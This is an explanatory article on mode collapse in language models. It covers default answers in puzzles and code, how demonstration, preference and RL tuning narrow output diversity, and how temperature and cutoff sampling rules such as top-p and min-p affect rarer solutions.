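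A word's overall frequency is a crude test of whether it will be the default answer, because models are trained to predict which words follow a particular context. People may write about potatoes more often but still give a carrot as their example of a vegetable. Parikh's results for untuned models fit this idea. Given about six leading candidates per category, these models already ranked the 105 models' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

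But frequency in context probably can't explain the size of the lead. In surveys of American students, 31% named oak as their first tree. Across the 20 categories that the surveys shared with the census, the top answer made up 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. The surveys only approximate what the training text contains, but the difference suggests that something amplifies the initial preference, most likely later tuning.

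Fiction has defaults that are even harder to explain by popularity. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by giving four models simple requests such as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias, a name that was 900 times as frequent as in 2,700 contemporary novels. Such words were similarly rare in amateur stories written in response to prompts on Reddit, which are a closer comparison than novels because they also answer a request. The words were also uncommon in Olmo 3's training data. Only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of the 11 words that Hamilton and Mimno found most typical of model-written fiction.

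*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared fictional names with official registers. Across 19 models, 18% of the named characters in English stories were called Elara. That name was outside the top 100 in the American register used for comparison, where the most popular name, Jacob, had a share of 0.7%.

### The first solution in a search

Popularity should hardly matter in the puzzles that Hou and Tang designed. Each puzzle has five entities, E1 to E5, five values, V1 to V5, and a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2". The facts leave exactly two, four or six valid assignments. Hou and Tang gave 72 of these puzzles to four open models, 32 times each. They also used 48 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a public set of written puzzles about who lives in which house, and removed clues until each had two to four solutions.

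Each model strongly favoured one solution, and different models often favoured the same one. Any two of the three main models agreed on 63% to 81% of the symbolic puzzles. If one of them had chosen evenly among the solutions, they would have agreed on about 30%.

Hou and Tang found that the models behave as if they search for a solution in a particular order and report the first one they find. A small timetable shows how this can produce a default. Ann, Ben and Cal must each give a talk on a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Ben is away on Wednesday. There are four valid schedules:

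| Schedule | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| 2 | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday |
| 3 | Wednesday | Monday | Tuesday |
| 4 | Wednesday | Tuesday | Monday |

A search in name order starts with Ann and gives her the first available day, Monday. Ben then gets Tuesday and Cal gets Wednesday, which is schedule 1. A search that schedules the most constrained person first starts with Ben, who has only two possible days. It gives him Monday, then gives Ann Tuesday and Cal Wednesday, which is schedule 2. Software for solving such problems has long used the second method, known as the *minimum-remaining-values* heuristic. A model that followed it would return schedule 2 every time, although the other three schedules are just as good.

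Hou and Tang had formed this hypothesis from earlier answers, so they tested it on 48 new puzzles, each presented in four ways, and recorded their predictions before running the models. In the cases they focused on, where the two searches lead to different solutions, 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers matched the search that starts with the most constrained item, and 11% to 16% matched the search that follows name order. Across all cases, the most-constrained-first search predicted the model's default 63% to 69% of the time, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

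The rule leaves many answers unexplained. When Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and random choice to the answers, the procedures accounted for only about half to three-quarters of them. Even when the answers fit the rule, the models may not be applying it. In these puzzles the entity with the fewest options always appears in the most exclusions, so a model that started with the most frequently mentioned entity would behave in the same way.

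The search explanation also predicts that listing the values in a different order in the prompt can change the default. If the timetable listed the days from Wednesday to Monday, a search that started with Ben would give him Tuesday, Ann Wednesday and Cal Monday, so the default would move from schedule 2 to schedule 4 although the problem is the same. To test this, Hou and Tang replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words, which have no familiar order, and reversed their order in the prompt. This raised the share of the newly predicted solution by 38 to 42 percentage points. Reversing the order of the exclusions for each entity raised it by only 4 to 7 points. A search would produce this difference because it tries values in the order given but has to check every exclusion wherever it appears. On ZebraLogic, reversing the values had an effect of 33 to 41 points.

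The models also followed search orders given in the prompt. When the prompt specified the order in which to consider the entities and values in the symbolic puzzles, the solution that a search in that order reaches first became 39 to 72 percentage points more common.

*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) gave people and models puzzles with several solutions. According to Hou and Tang's summary, changes that leave the solutions essentially the same, such as reflecting the board, shifted the models' answers. Previously solved puzzles influenced people's answers more than the models'.

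### Rare solutions within reach

A solution that appears in 5% of answers might be too hard for the model to work out, or the model might find it easily but usually stop at another one first. To tell which, Hou and Tang added facts until only the chosen solution remained. In the timetable, the extra fact "Cal speaks on Tuesday" leaves only schedule 3.

With these cues, the models almost always gave the chosen solution. On the six-solution puzzles, the solutions that come last in name order appeared in only 4% to 10% of ordinary answers. With a cue, average success was 95% to 100% at every position in that order. Average success was lower on ZebraLogic, at 77% to 100%, but the models still found the other solutions about as reliably as the default.

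When Hou and Tang left an earlier answer in the conversation, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct became 15 to 33 points more likely to give it again. But its success at finding the other solutions when given a cue changed by less than one point.

These results show that the model can reach a rare solution when given a cue, but not that it considers that solution before returning the default. The cue makes the puzzle easier by ruling out every other solution and revealing part of the answer. A simple program that always stops at the first valid solution would also pass the test perfectly, even though it never looks at a second solution to the original puzzle.

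### Shuffling the presentation

If the default depends on the order of the options, changing that order between requests should produce more varied answers. Hou and Tang randomly relabelled the values and shuffled the facts for every request, then translated the answers back into the original labels. They measured *breadth*, the effective number of solutions as a percentage of all valid solutions.

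| Change to the prompt | Gain in breadth, symbolic puzzles | Gain in breadth, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled presentation | 28 to 39 points | 13 to 26 points |
| Randomly drawn search order | 26 to 42 points | 11 to 24 points |
| Instruction to choose at random | −2 to +2 points | +1 to +5 points |

On the six-solution puzzles, shuffling the presentation raised the effective number of solutions for Qwen3-1.7B from about 2.5 to 4.6, while validity fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. The first two methods each lowered validity by at most 3 points on the symbolic puzzles and 4 points on ZebraLogic.

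Telling a model to choose a solution at random hardly helped. This makes sense if the model returns the first solution it finds, since the instruction doesn't change the order of the search. Shuffling varies the prompt, so even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt could return different solutions.

Order doesn't fully explain the default on ZebraLogic. After shuffling, the default's share of valid answers was still 11 to 13 percentage points higher than the search procedures predicted. Exposure in training doesn't seem to explain this gap. The original puzzles are public, and the models might have seen each one's single official solution, but they gave that solution about as often as predicted, with a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 points. Hou and Tang could not identify what caused the gap. They tested only small puzzles with known solutions, and the same search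 rule may not apply to code or prose.

### How context changes the algorithm

A request for code usually arrives with other text, such as a description of the project or the assistant's role. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, tested whether this context affects which algorithm a model chooses. They ran 46,535 tests on 11 programming tasks with 15 model configurations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly at temperature 0. The description of each task stayed the same, and the researchers added a short cue or left it out. They then ran the code and used a program to identify its algorithm. (The program agreed with a manual check in 87% of cases.)

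Some of the cues had very large effects:

| Task | Algorithm | Highest share | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every node of a tree | Recursion | 89%, when asked for readability | 0%, when asked to save memory |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | Python's `eval` function | 70%, for a prototype | 6%, for an interview |
| Calculate Fibonacci numbers | Matrix exponentiation | 43%, as a professor | 0%, as a junior developer |

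These differences can matter even when the code passes its tests. Python's `eval`, for example, runs any text it receives as code, which is dangerous if the text comes from an attacker. Pass@k measures only correctness, so it doesn't detect such differences. On one HumanEval problem, Claude had a perfect score whether the prompt mentioned performance or readability, but it used a fast method for finding prime numbers in all five runs with the performance prompt and a simpler, slower one in all five with the readability prompt.

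A request to save memory should change which algorithm a model chooses, but irrelevant details, such as a team name, project codename, colour or random identifier, sometimes appeared to change it too. For every model, task and type of cue, Narula and colleagues calculated the largest difference in any algorithm's share between two cues of that type. This difference averaged 67 percentage points for meaningful cues and 26 for irrelevant ones. In some cases, an algorithm's share went from 0% with one cue to 100% with another. The median for irrelevant cues was zero, so they made no difference in at least half of those cases.

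The average of 26 points probably overstates the effect of irrelevant words. It comes from five models, with each prompt run only five times per model, so one unusual answer shifts an algorithm's share by 20 points. Taking the largest difference among up to ten cues tends to select these chance shifts. Even at temperature 0, repeating an identical prompt produced more than one algorithm in 16.5% of cases. Narula and colleagues ran six conditions 20 times each and got a single algorithm across all 20 runs of each condition, but none of those conditions used an irrelevant cue.

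The results from the Fibonacci task, pooled across all the models, are better evidence. Without a cue, 35% of the programs saved memory by storing only the last two numbers. With random identifiers in the prompt, 68% to 84% did. The figure without a cue was about 46% in other runs, so it varies by chance, but it is still well below 68%. Irrelevant text can apparently strengthen a default, though it isn't clear why.

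Frequency may also explain why meaningful cues have an effect. A model learns which code is common in a given context, and code by professors probably differs from code for prototypes. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, models used deprecated functions in 70% to 90% of cases when the surrounding code was outdated, but in only 9% to 18% when it was up to date. Narula and colleagues suggest that a cue may activate patterns associated with a field, but they did not test what happens inside the models. Different models can react differently to the same cue. Asked to act as a professor, Claude Sonnet 4 solved the Fibonacci task with matrix exponentiation and passed every test. GPT-5 tried the same method in four of five runs and failed them all, while Gemini 3 Flash used plain recursion.

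Of the remedies Narula and colleagues tested, naming the algorithm was the most reliable. In 120 further runs that did this, with three models and three tasks, every program passed its tests and 118 used the requested algorithm, after the researchers merged different labels for the same method. GPT-5 now wrote correct matrix exponentiation in all five runs. In the two exceptions, GPT-5 visited the nodes of a tree in a more familiar order instead of the rare one requested. Much like the cues in the puzzles, naming an algorithm lets the model produce the alternative, but the user has to know that the alternative exists.

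## Why does tuning on demonstrations and preferences narrow the answers?

Word frequency partly explains why a model names oak when asked for a tree, but models name oak far more often than people do. Post-training probably amplifies the initial preference, though researchers at first attributed this to the wrong part of post-training.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave much more confident and uniform answers than its base model, davinci. The original title attributed this to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a form of preference tuning in which a separate *reward model* learns to predict people's judgements, and the language model then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Conjecture later added a correction after several sources said that OpenAI had never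 used RLHF on that model. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied answers than base models.

### Learning from a few teachers

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same loss as pretraining, so it also pulls a model towards the frequencies in its data. But the demonstrations usually come from far fewer sources than the pretraining text. Suppose a base model gives three approaches to a problem probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two teacher models then write equal numbers of demonstrations. One uses the approaches 90%, 10% and 0% of the time, and the other 80%, 15% and 5%. Together, their demonstrations contain the approaches in proportions of 85%, 12.5% and 2.5%. A model that learns these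 proportions has an effective number of approaches of about 1.4, down from 2.6. The second and third approaches become less likely because they are rare in the demonstrations, even though nothing in the data marks them as worse.

Adding teachers helps only if they differ. If three teachers each used a different approach 90% of the time and the other two approaches 5% of the time each, their combined answers would be an even mixture, although each teacher is narrow. In practice, models from different developers often share a default, such as the river metaphor for time, so a third or fourth teacher may add little.

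Demonstrations also teach a model a style of answering, such as how to open a reply and order its steps. This can narrow the choice of solution too, because the first few tokens often commit a reply to one approach. Karouzos and colleagues cite evidence that even the chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the model's, reduces variety.

### How a taste for familiar text sharpens the distribution

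Preference tuning relies on people judging which reply is better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*. They cite psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged statements more truthful when they were easy to process. They also show mathematically how such a bias could narrow a model's answers.

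They first assume that the reward for a reply $y$ has two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's true quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The probability that the base model gives the reply, $p_0(y)$, serves as a measure of how typical it is. The paper also includes a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the result. If $\alpha$ is zero, the score depends only on quality, but if it is positive, the more typical of two equally good replies scores higher.

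The second assumption concerns the training objective. RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

The tuned model gives each reply a probability $p(y)$. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Developers include this penalty so that the model keeps writing coherent text as tuning increases its reward. The penalty's strength is $\beta$, and a small $\beta$ lets the model move far from its starting distribution.

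To find the best possible $p$, define a new distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of $p^*$ gives

$$J = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $p$ and $p^*$ are the same. So $p^*$ is the distribution that optimizes the training objective.

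The last step is to put the biased reward into $p^*$. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln p_0(y)}$ equals $p_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, the two powers of $p_0$ combine:

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which sharpens the base distribution. If the three approaches from before are equally good, their quality factors are equal and cancel. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, $\gamma$ is 3, so the probabilities become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008 before rescaling.

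| $\gamma$ | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.6 |

For single choices like these, a $\gamma$ of 3 has the same effect as sampling the base model at a temperature of one third. But the sharpening is part of the model, so it remains when the user samples at temperature 1. In longer text, the exponent applies to the probability of each complete reply. A solution that the base model nearly always words in the same way therefore becomes more likely relative to one whose probability is spread over many wordings.

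Typicality matters most when answers are about equally good, because it breaks the tie. A real difference in quality can outweigh it, but that difference has to be larger than it would without the bias. Without the bias, approach C would be as likely as A if its true quality were about $0.9\beta$ higher. With $\gamma$ at 3, it would have to be about $2.7\beta$ higher.

### Testing for the bias

Zhang and colleagues looked for a positive $\alpha$ in HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They tested whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

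Raters did favour more typical responses. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the gap in typicality grew by one standard deviation, the odds that raters judged the more typical response more helpful rose by 42% to 47%. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for differences in correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

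These results don't show that raters liked the responses *because* they were typical. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and a clear, fluent response may be both more probable and more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) similarly argues that a test of whether judges like novel writing has to compare texts of equal value, because improbable text is often defective. Matching responses on correctness only partly equalises their value.

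The size of the estimate is also hard to use, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For two replies of 200 tokens each, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 on the first scale is only about 0.003 on the second. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, $\gamma$ would then be 1.03, which would hardly change the 50–30–20 split. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, it would be nearly 4. The test therefore supports a positive $\alpha$ but doesn't show how much sharpening to expect. It also involved no training, so it can't show that models tuned on these ratings lose variety as a result.

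Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler check on four other preference datasets with five base models. The base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This check did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 rather than people made the judgements.

Developers now use models as judges to produce much of their preference data. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that models seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer any text they find easy to predict. It finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging. If so, replacing human raters with models would not remove typicality bias, but the bias may not grow much as each generation of models judges the next.

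### A single peak without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula for $p^*$ but don't assume any bias. They compare the probabilities of two replies in the best possible distribution:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{p_0(y_1)}{p_0(y_2)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

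A small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. Suppose a reward model scores the three approaches at 1.00, 1.02 and 1.01, differences so small that they may be noise. The outcome then depends almost entirely on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Approach A (score 1.00) | Approach B (score 1.02) | Approach C (score 1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
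| 0.001 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the penalty's strength. At that value, a score difference of 0.1 between two initially equally likely replies makes the higher-scoring one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. With no penalty, the optimal model would produce only the highest-scoring replies. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, criticised plain reward maximisation for causing this kind of collapse.

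*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula but concludes that the KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because it uses "collapse" in a different sense. Its proof shows that every answer keeps some probability if the base model gave it any. But an answer with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ will never be sampled in practice.

When two replies get exactly the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. This is common in RLVR, where a program gives every correct answer the same score. If two correct answers begin at 50% and 5%, the first is still ten times as likely as the second at the optimum, for any value of $\beta$.

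GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They repeated the training at several values of $\beta$, and in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula for the optimum can't fully explain this, because the optimum would have preserved the base model's preference for 1, but some runs settled on 2.

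The learning process can add its own pressure. In a simple softmax model trained only to maximise expected reward, each answer's logit rises at a rate of

$$p(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong answer 30%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.7, so the first answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second's at 0.06. The common answer pulls further ahead even though both earn the same reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly locates the problem in the maximisation of expected reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterforce that developers must tune carefully. The paper's remedy divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more.

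### Comparing the two explanations

The two accounts are compatible, since both follow from the same optimum, but they predict different defaults. Typicality bias raises the reward of whatever the base model already favours, so the tuned model's default should be the same as the base model's. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that if $\beta$ is small enough, the default becomes the reply with the highest reward, even if the base model rarely produced it. This is why approach B overtakes A in the table above.

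The defaults described earlier include some of each kind. In the census of one-word answers, untuned models already ranked the tuned models' favourite first in more than half of the categories, which fits typicality bias. The lighthouses and characters called Elias fit less well, because both were uncommon in human fiction and in Olmo 3's training data. A small reward advantage or a narrow set of demonstrations could have produced them. (A word that is rare overall might still be the base model's likeliest choice straight after a request for a story, so these examples don't rule out typicality bias.)

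The accounts also suggest different remedies. Less biased raters would reduce $\alpha$, but a small $\beta$ would still magnify any remaining differences between scores. In both cases, nothing in the objective rewards variety, because the reward model scores one reply at a time. A hundred copies of a good joke get the same total score as a hundred different jokes of the same quality.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method gives every reply above a quality threshold a bonus that cancels the base model's preference. For equally good replies, this amounts to setting $\alpha$ to $-\beta$ in the typicality formula, so the exponent $\gamma$ becomes zero and all good replies become equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced the two numbers about equally often.

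The results on real requests were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations with a chatbot and tested it on creative questions. The better of two versions of the method averaged 4.6 distinct answers, compared with 4.0 for a standard reinforcement-learning method, and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But its embedding diversity was 0.19, the same as the standard method's and below the model's 0.22 before training.

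### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

To find out how much each stage contributes in a real model, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 *checkpoints* (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They generated 16 responses to every prompt with each checkpoint and measured the embedding diversity of those responses, ignoring any reasoning tokens.

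The checkpoints come from three lines of training that start from the same base model. Think and Instruct used demonstrations, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. RL-Zero used only reinforcement learning.

| | Demonstrations | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
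| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

(The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.)

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened before preference tuning began, so typicality bias among raters can't have caused it directly. That bias may still have shaped the teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, since both had already been through their own post-training.

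Instruct's demonstrations came from a wider range of sources, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data influences where diversity is lost. The comparison is less direct than it looks in the table, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. Only 38% of the diversity remained at that point, and the new demonstrations raised it to 62%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can therefore widen a model's answers as well as narrow them.

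The cause of the difference is less certain. The new data also left out reasoning and included examples of calling software functions, and the sources that Karouzos and colleagues name are all OpenAI models. An experiment that varied only the number of teachers would give a clearer answer.

Preference tuning had more variety to remove in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model has already narrowed, the chosen and rejected replies resemble each other, so training on them changes little. The average also hides large differences between tasks:

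| Instruct's embedding diversity | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

No single stage of tuning narrows the answers in every model. Preference tuning made the summaries far more alike and the mathematical answers slightly more varied, but the stories had already lost about half of their variety before that stage. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that in other models, fine-tuning on demonstrations preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

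Sampling settings don't explain the losses. Every model ran at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average diversity would have been 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the drop to about 0.12 would have been larger.

The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety but were much weaker than Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so their stories were about as good as the base model's.

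### Wrong answers removed and right answers lost

Some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost consisted of wrong answers. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared diversity over all outputs, $D_a$, with diversity over the correct ones alone, $D_c$. The share of the loss that removing errors can't explain is

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

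On HumanEval, for example, the base model scored 0.411 over all its programs but only 0.123 over the correct ones, while the instruct model scored 0.093 and 0.091. The score fell by 0.318 over all programs but by only 0.032, about a tenth as much, over the correct ones.

On three sets of mathematical problems, 57% to 64% of the lost diversity was also missing among the correct answers, compared with 83% on IFEval. For MBPP, another set of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues report 38%, but their own averages suggest 65%, since Think's diversity fell by 0.202 over all outputs and by 0.132 over correct ones. When they compared the structure of the correct programs instead of their embeddings, the diversity score fell from 0.93 to 0.59, where 1 means that two programs have no structure in common.

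All these shares are approximate, because $D_c$ requires at least two correct outputs for a problem. The base model produced two mainly on problems that were easy for it, while the tuned models also did so on harder ones, so the figures for correct answers come from partly different sets of problems.

Stories and questions about values have no wrong answers to remove in this sense. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think's answers were 78% less diverse than the base model's. Its stories were 63% less diverse, yet a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred them to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The same training can evidently make stories both better and less varied. However, if model judges favour predictable text, the comparison may overstate the quality of the tuned models' stories. The judge also compared stories one pair at a time, so the results don't reflect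 how often a model repeats nearly the same story.

### Models that vary too much

Some models give more varied answers than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured variety with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. It equals the sum of the squared shares of the answers, $C = \sum_s q_s^2$, which is the inverse of the effective number of answers. They divided each model's collision probability by the human one. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers are more varied than people's.

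They tested four small models already tuned to follow instructions, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the first test, the models answered questions from three large opinion surveys as if they were people from particular demographic groups. Three of the models gave answers that were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

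The second test used CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the researchers compared the programs' structure. Because whole programs rarely match exactly, they used the average similarity of two programs instead of the chance of a match. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were too narrow, and both Qwen models were too varied.

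The extra variety in the Qwen models' code may not be useful, because some of it may consist of mistakes, as with the base model on HumanEval. The human programs had all passed the site's tests, but the models' programs only had to be readable as Python.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on human answers. All four models came within 10% of the human level on all three surveys after about 3,000 examples. On CodeNet, training on accepted human programs moved every model's ratio closer to 1, lowering it for the Gemma models and raising it for the Qwen models.

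Small datasets sometimes made things worse. Early in its training on the American General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B went from near the human level to a ratio of 2.22 before it recovered. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that the collision probability is 0.5. One model trained on a small sample might learn a 60–40 split and another a 40–60 split. They are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52. In general, if $p_s$ is the true share of answer $s$ and $b_s$ is a model's average error on it over many training runs, then

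$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{model}}] - C_{\text{human}} = \text{variance} + \sum_s b_s^2 + 2\sum_s p_s b_s.$$

The first two terms can only make a model look narrower than people. The last term is negative when the model gives common answers too little probability, which may happen if its initial distribution is too even. It can then outweigh the other two, so limited data can leave a model either narrower or broader than people.

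With enough data, both kinds of error shrink. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that closely matches how often people give each answer therefore also matches how much their answers vary.

This result concerns fine-tuning on a sample of the distribution that the model should imitate. Think learned from two other models' demonstrations, and matching their distribution accurately narrowed its answers. Even with human data, if programmers use one algorithm 80% of the time, a model that learns from them should use it about 80% of the time. This kind of fine-tuning can remove the excess concentration, but the popular solution remains the default.

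## Can temperature and other sampling settings bring out rarer solutions?

Fine-tuning on human answers can bring a model's variety closer to people's, but it takes thousands of examples and access to the model. Sampling settings are much easier to change. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and a cutoff removes the least likely ones to keep the text readable. Together they can make answers somewhat more varied. Their main weakness is that both depend only on how likely a token is, and many good tokens are less likely than bad ones.

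### Three cutoff rules

All cutoff rules keep the most probable next tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, but they differ in where they set the cutoff. *Top-k* keeps a fixed number of tokens, $k$. *Top-p* adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches $p$. *Min-p*, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues introduced in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

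Suppose a user asks a model to name a tree, and each word is a single token:

| Next token | Probability | Top-k (3) | Top-p (0.9) | Min-p (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 58% | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| maple | 20% | 22% | 21% | 21% |
| pine | 11% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| rose (not a tree) | 5% | removed | 5% | 5% |
| willow | 3% | removed | removed | 3% |
| larch | 2% | removed | removed | removed |
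| table (not a tree) | 1% | removed | removed | removed |

The first three tokens add up to 89%, so top-p has to include "rose" to reach 90%. Min-p removes everything below 5% of 58%, or 2.9%, so it barely keeps "willow". With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold would be 5.8%, and min-p would keep the same three trees as top-k. No setting of any of these rules can keep "willow" and remove "rose", because "rose" ranks higher.

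All three rules also increase oak's share. A cutoff alone makes the default answer more common, and it helps rarer answers only by making a higher temperature usable.

It matters which of the two the software applies first. At temperature 2, the seven probabilities become 35%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 6% and 5%. The min-p threshold is now 5% of 35%, so every token passes, including "table". In general, min-p with fraction $b$ after temperature $T$ keeps a token if its original probability satisfies

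$$\frac{p(v)}{p_{\max}} \ge b^{T},$$

so the rule becomes more permissive as the temperature rises. If the software applies the cutoff first, it keeps the same five tokens at any temperature. Temperature 2 then flattens them to 39%, 23%, 17%, 12% and 9%.

Min-p is meant to adapt to how certain the model is. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence defining a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. At temperature 3, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight". In the middle of a fantasy story, where many words could come next, the two rules keep a similar range of tokens.

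### Settings act on tokens, not on solutions

In the earlier example of greedy decoding, opening A (60%) leads to ten equally likely endings and opening B (40%) to only one, so greedy decoding misses the most probable text, which is B's. Temperature also gives different results depending on whether it applies to single tokens, as it does in practice, or to complete texts:

| Temperature | Share of A, applied to each token | Share of A, applied to complete texts |
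|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 18% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 79% |

Neither version works directly on solutions, so the calculation is the same whether the ten A texts are ten wordings of one idea or ten different ideas.

A cutoff can remove even a fairly common solution if its probability is split among many first tokens. Suppose the default solution always starts with the same token, which has probability 80%, while an alternative can start with any of 20 tokens that have 1% each. Without a cutoff, one reply in five uses the alternative. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 removes every token below 4% (0.05 × 80%), so the alternative disappears. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only ten of those 20 tokens, which reduces the alternative's share to 11%.

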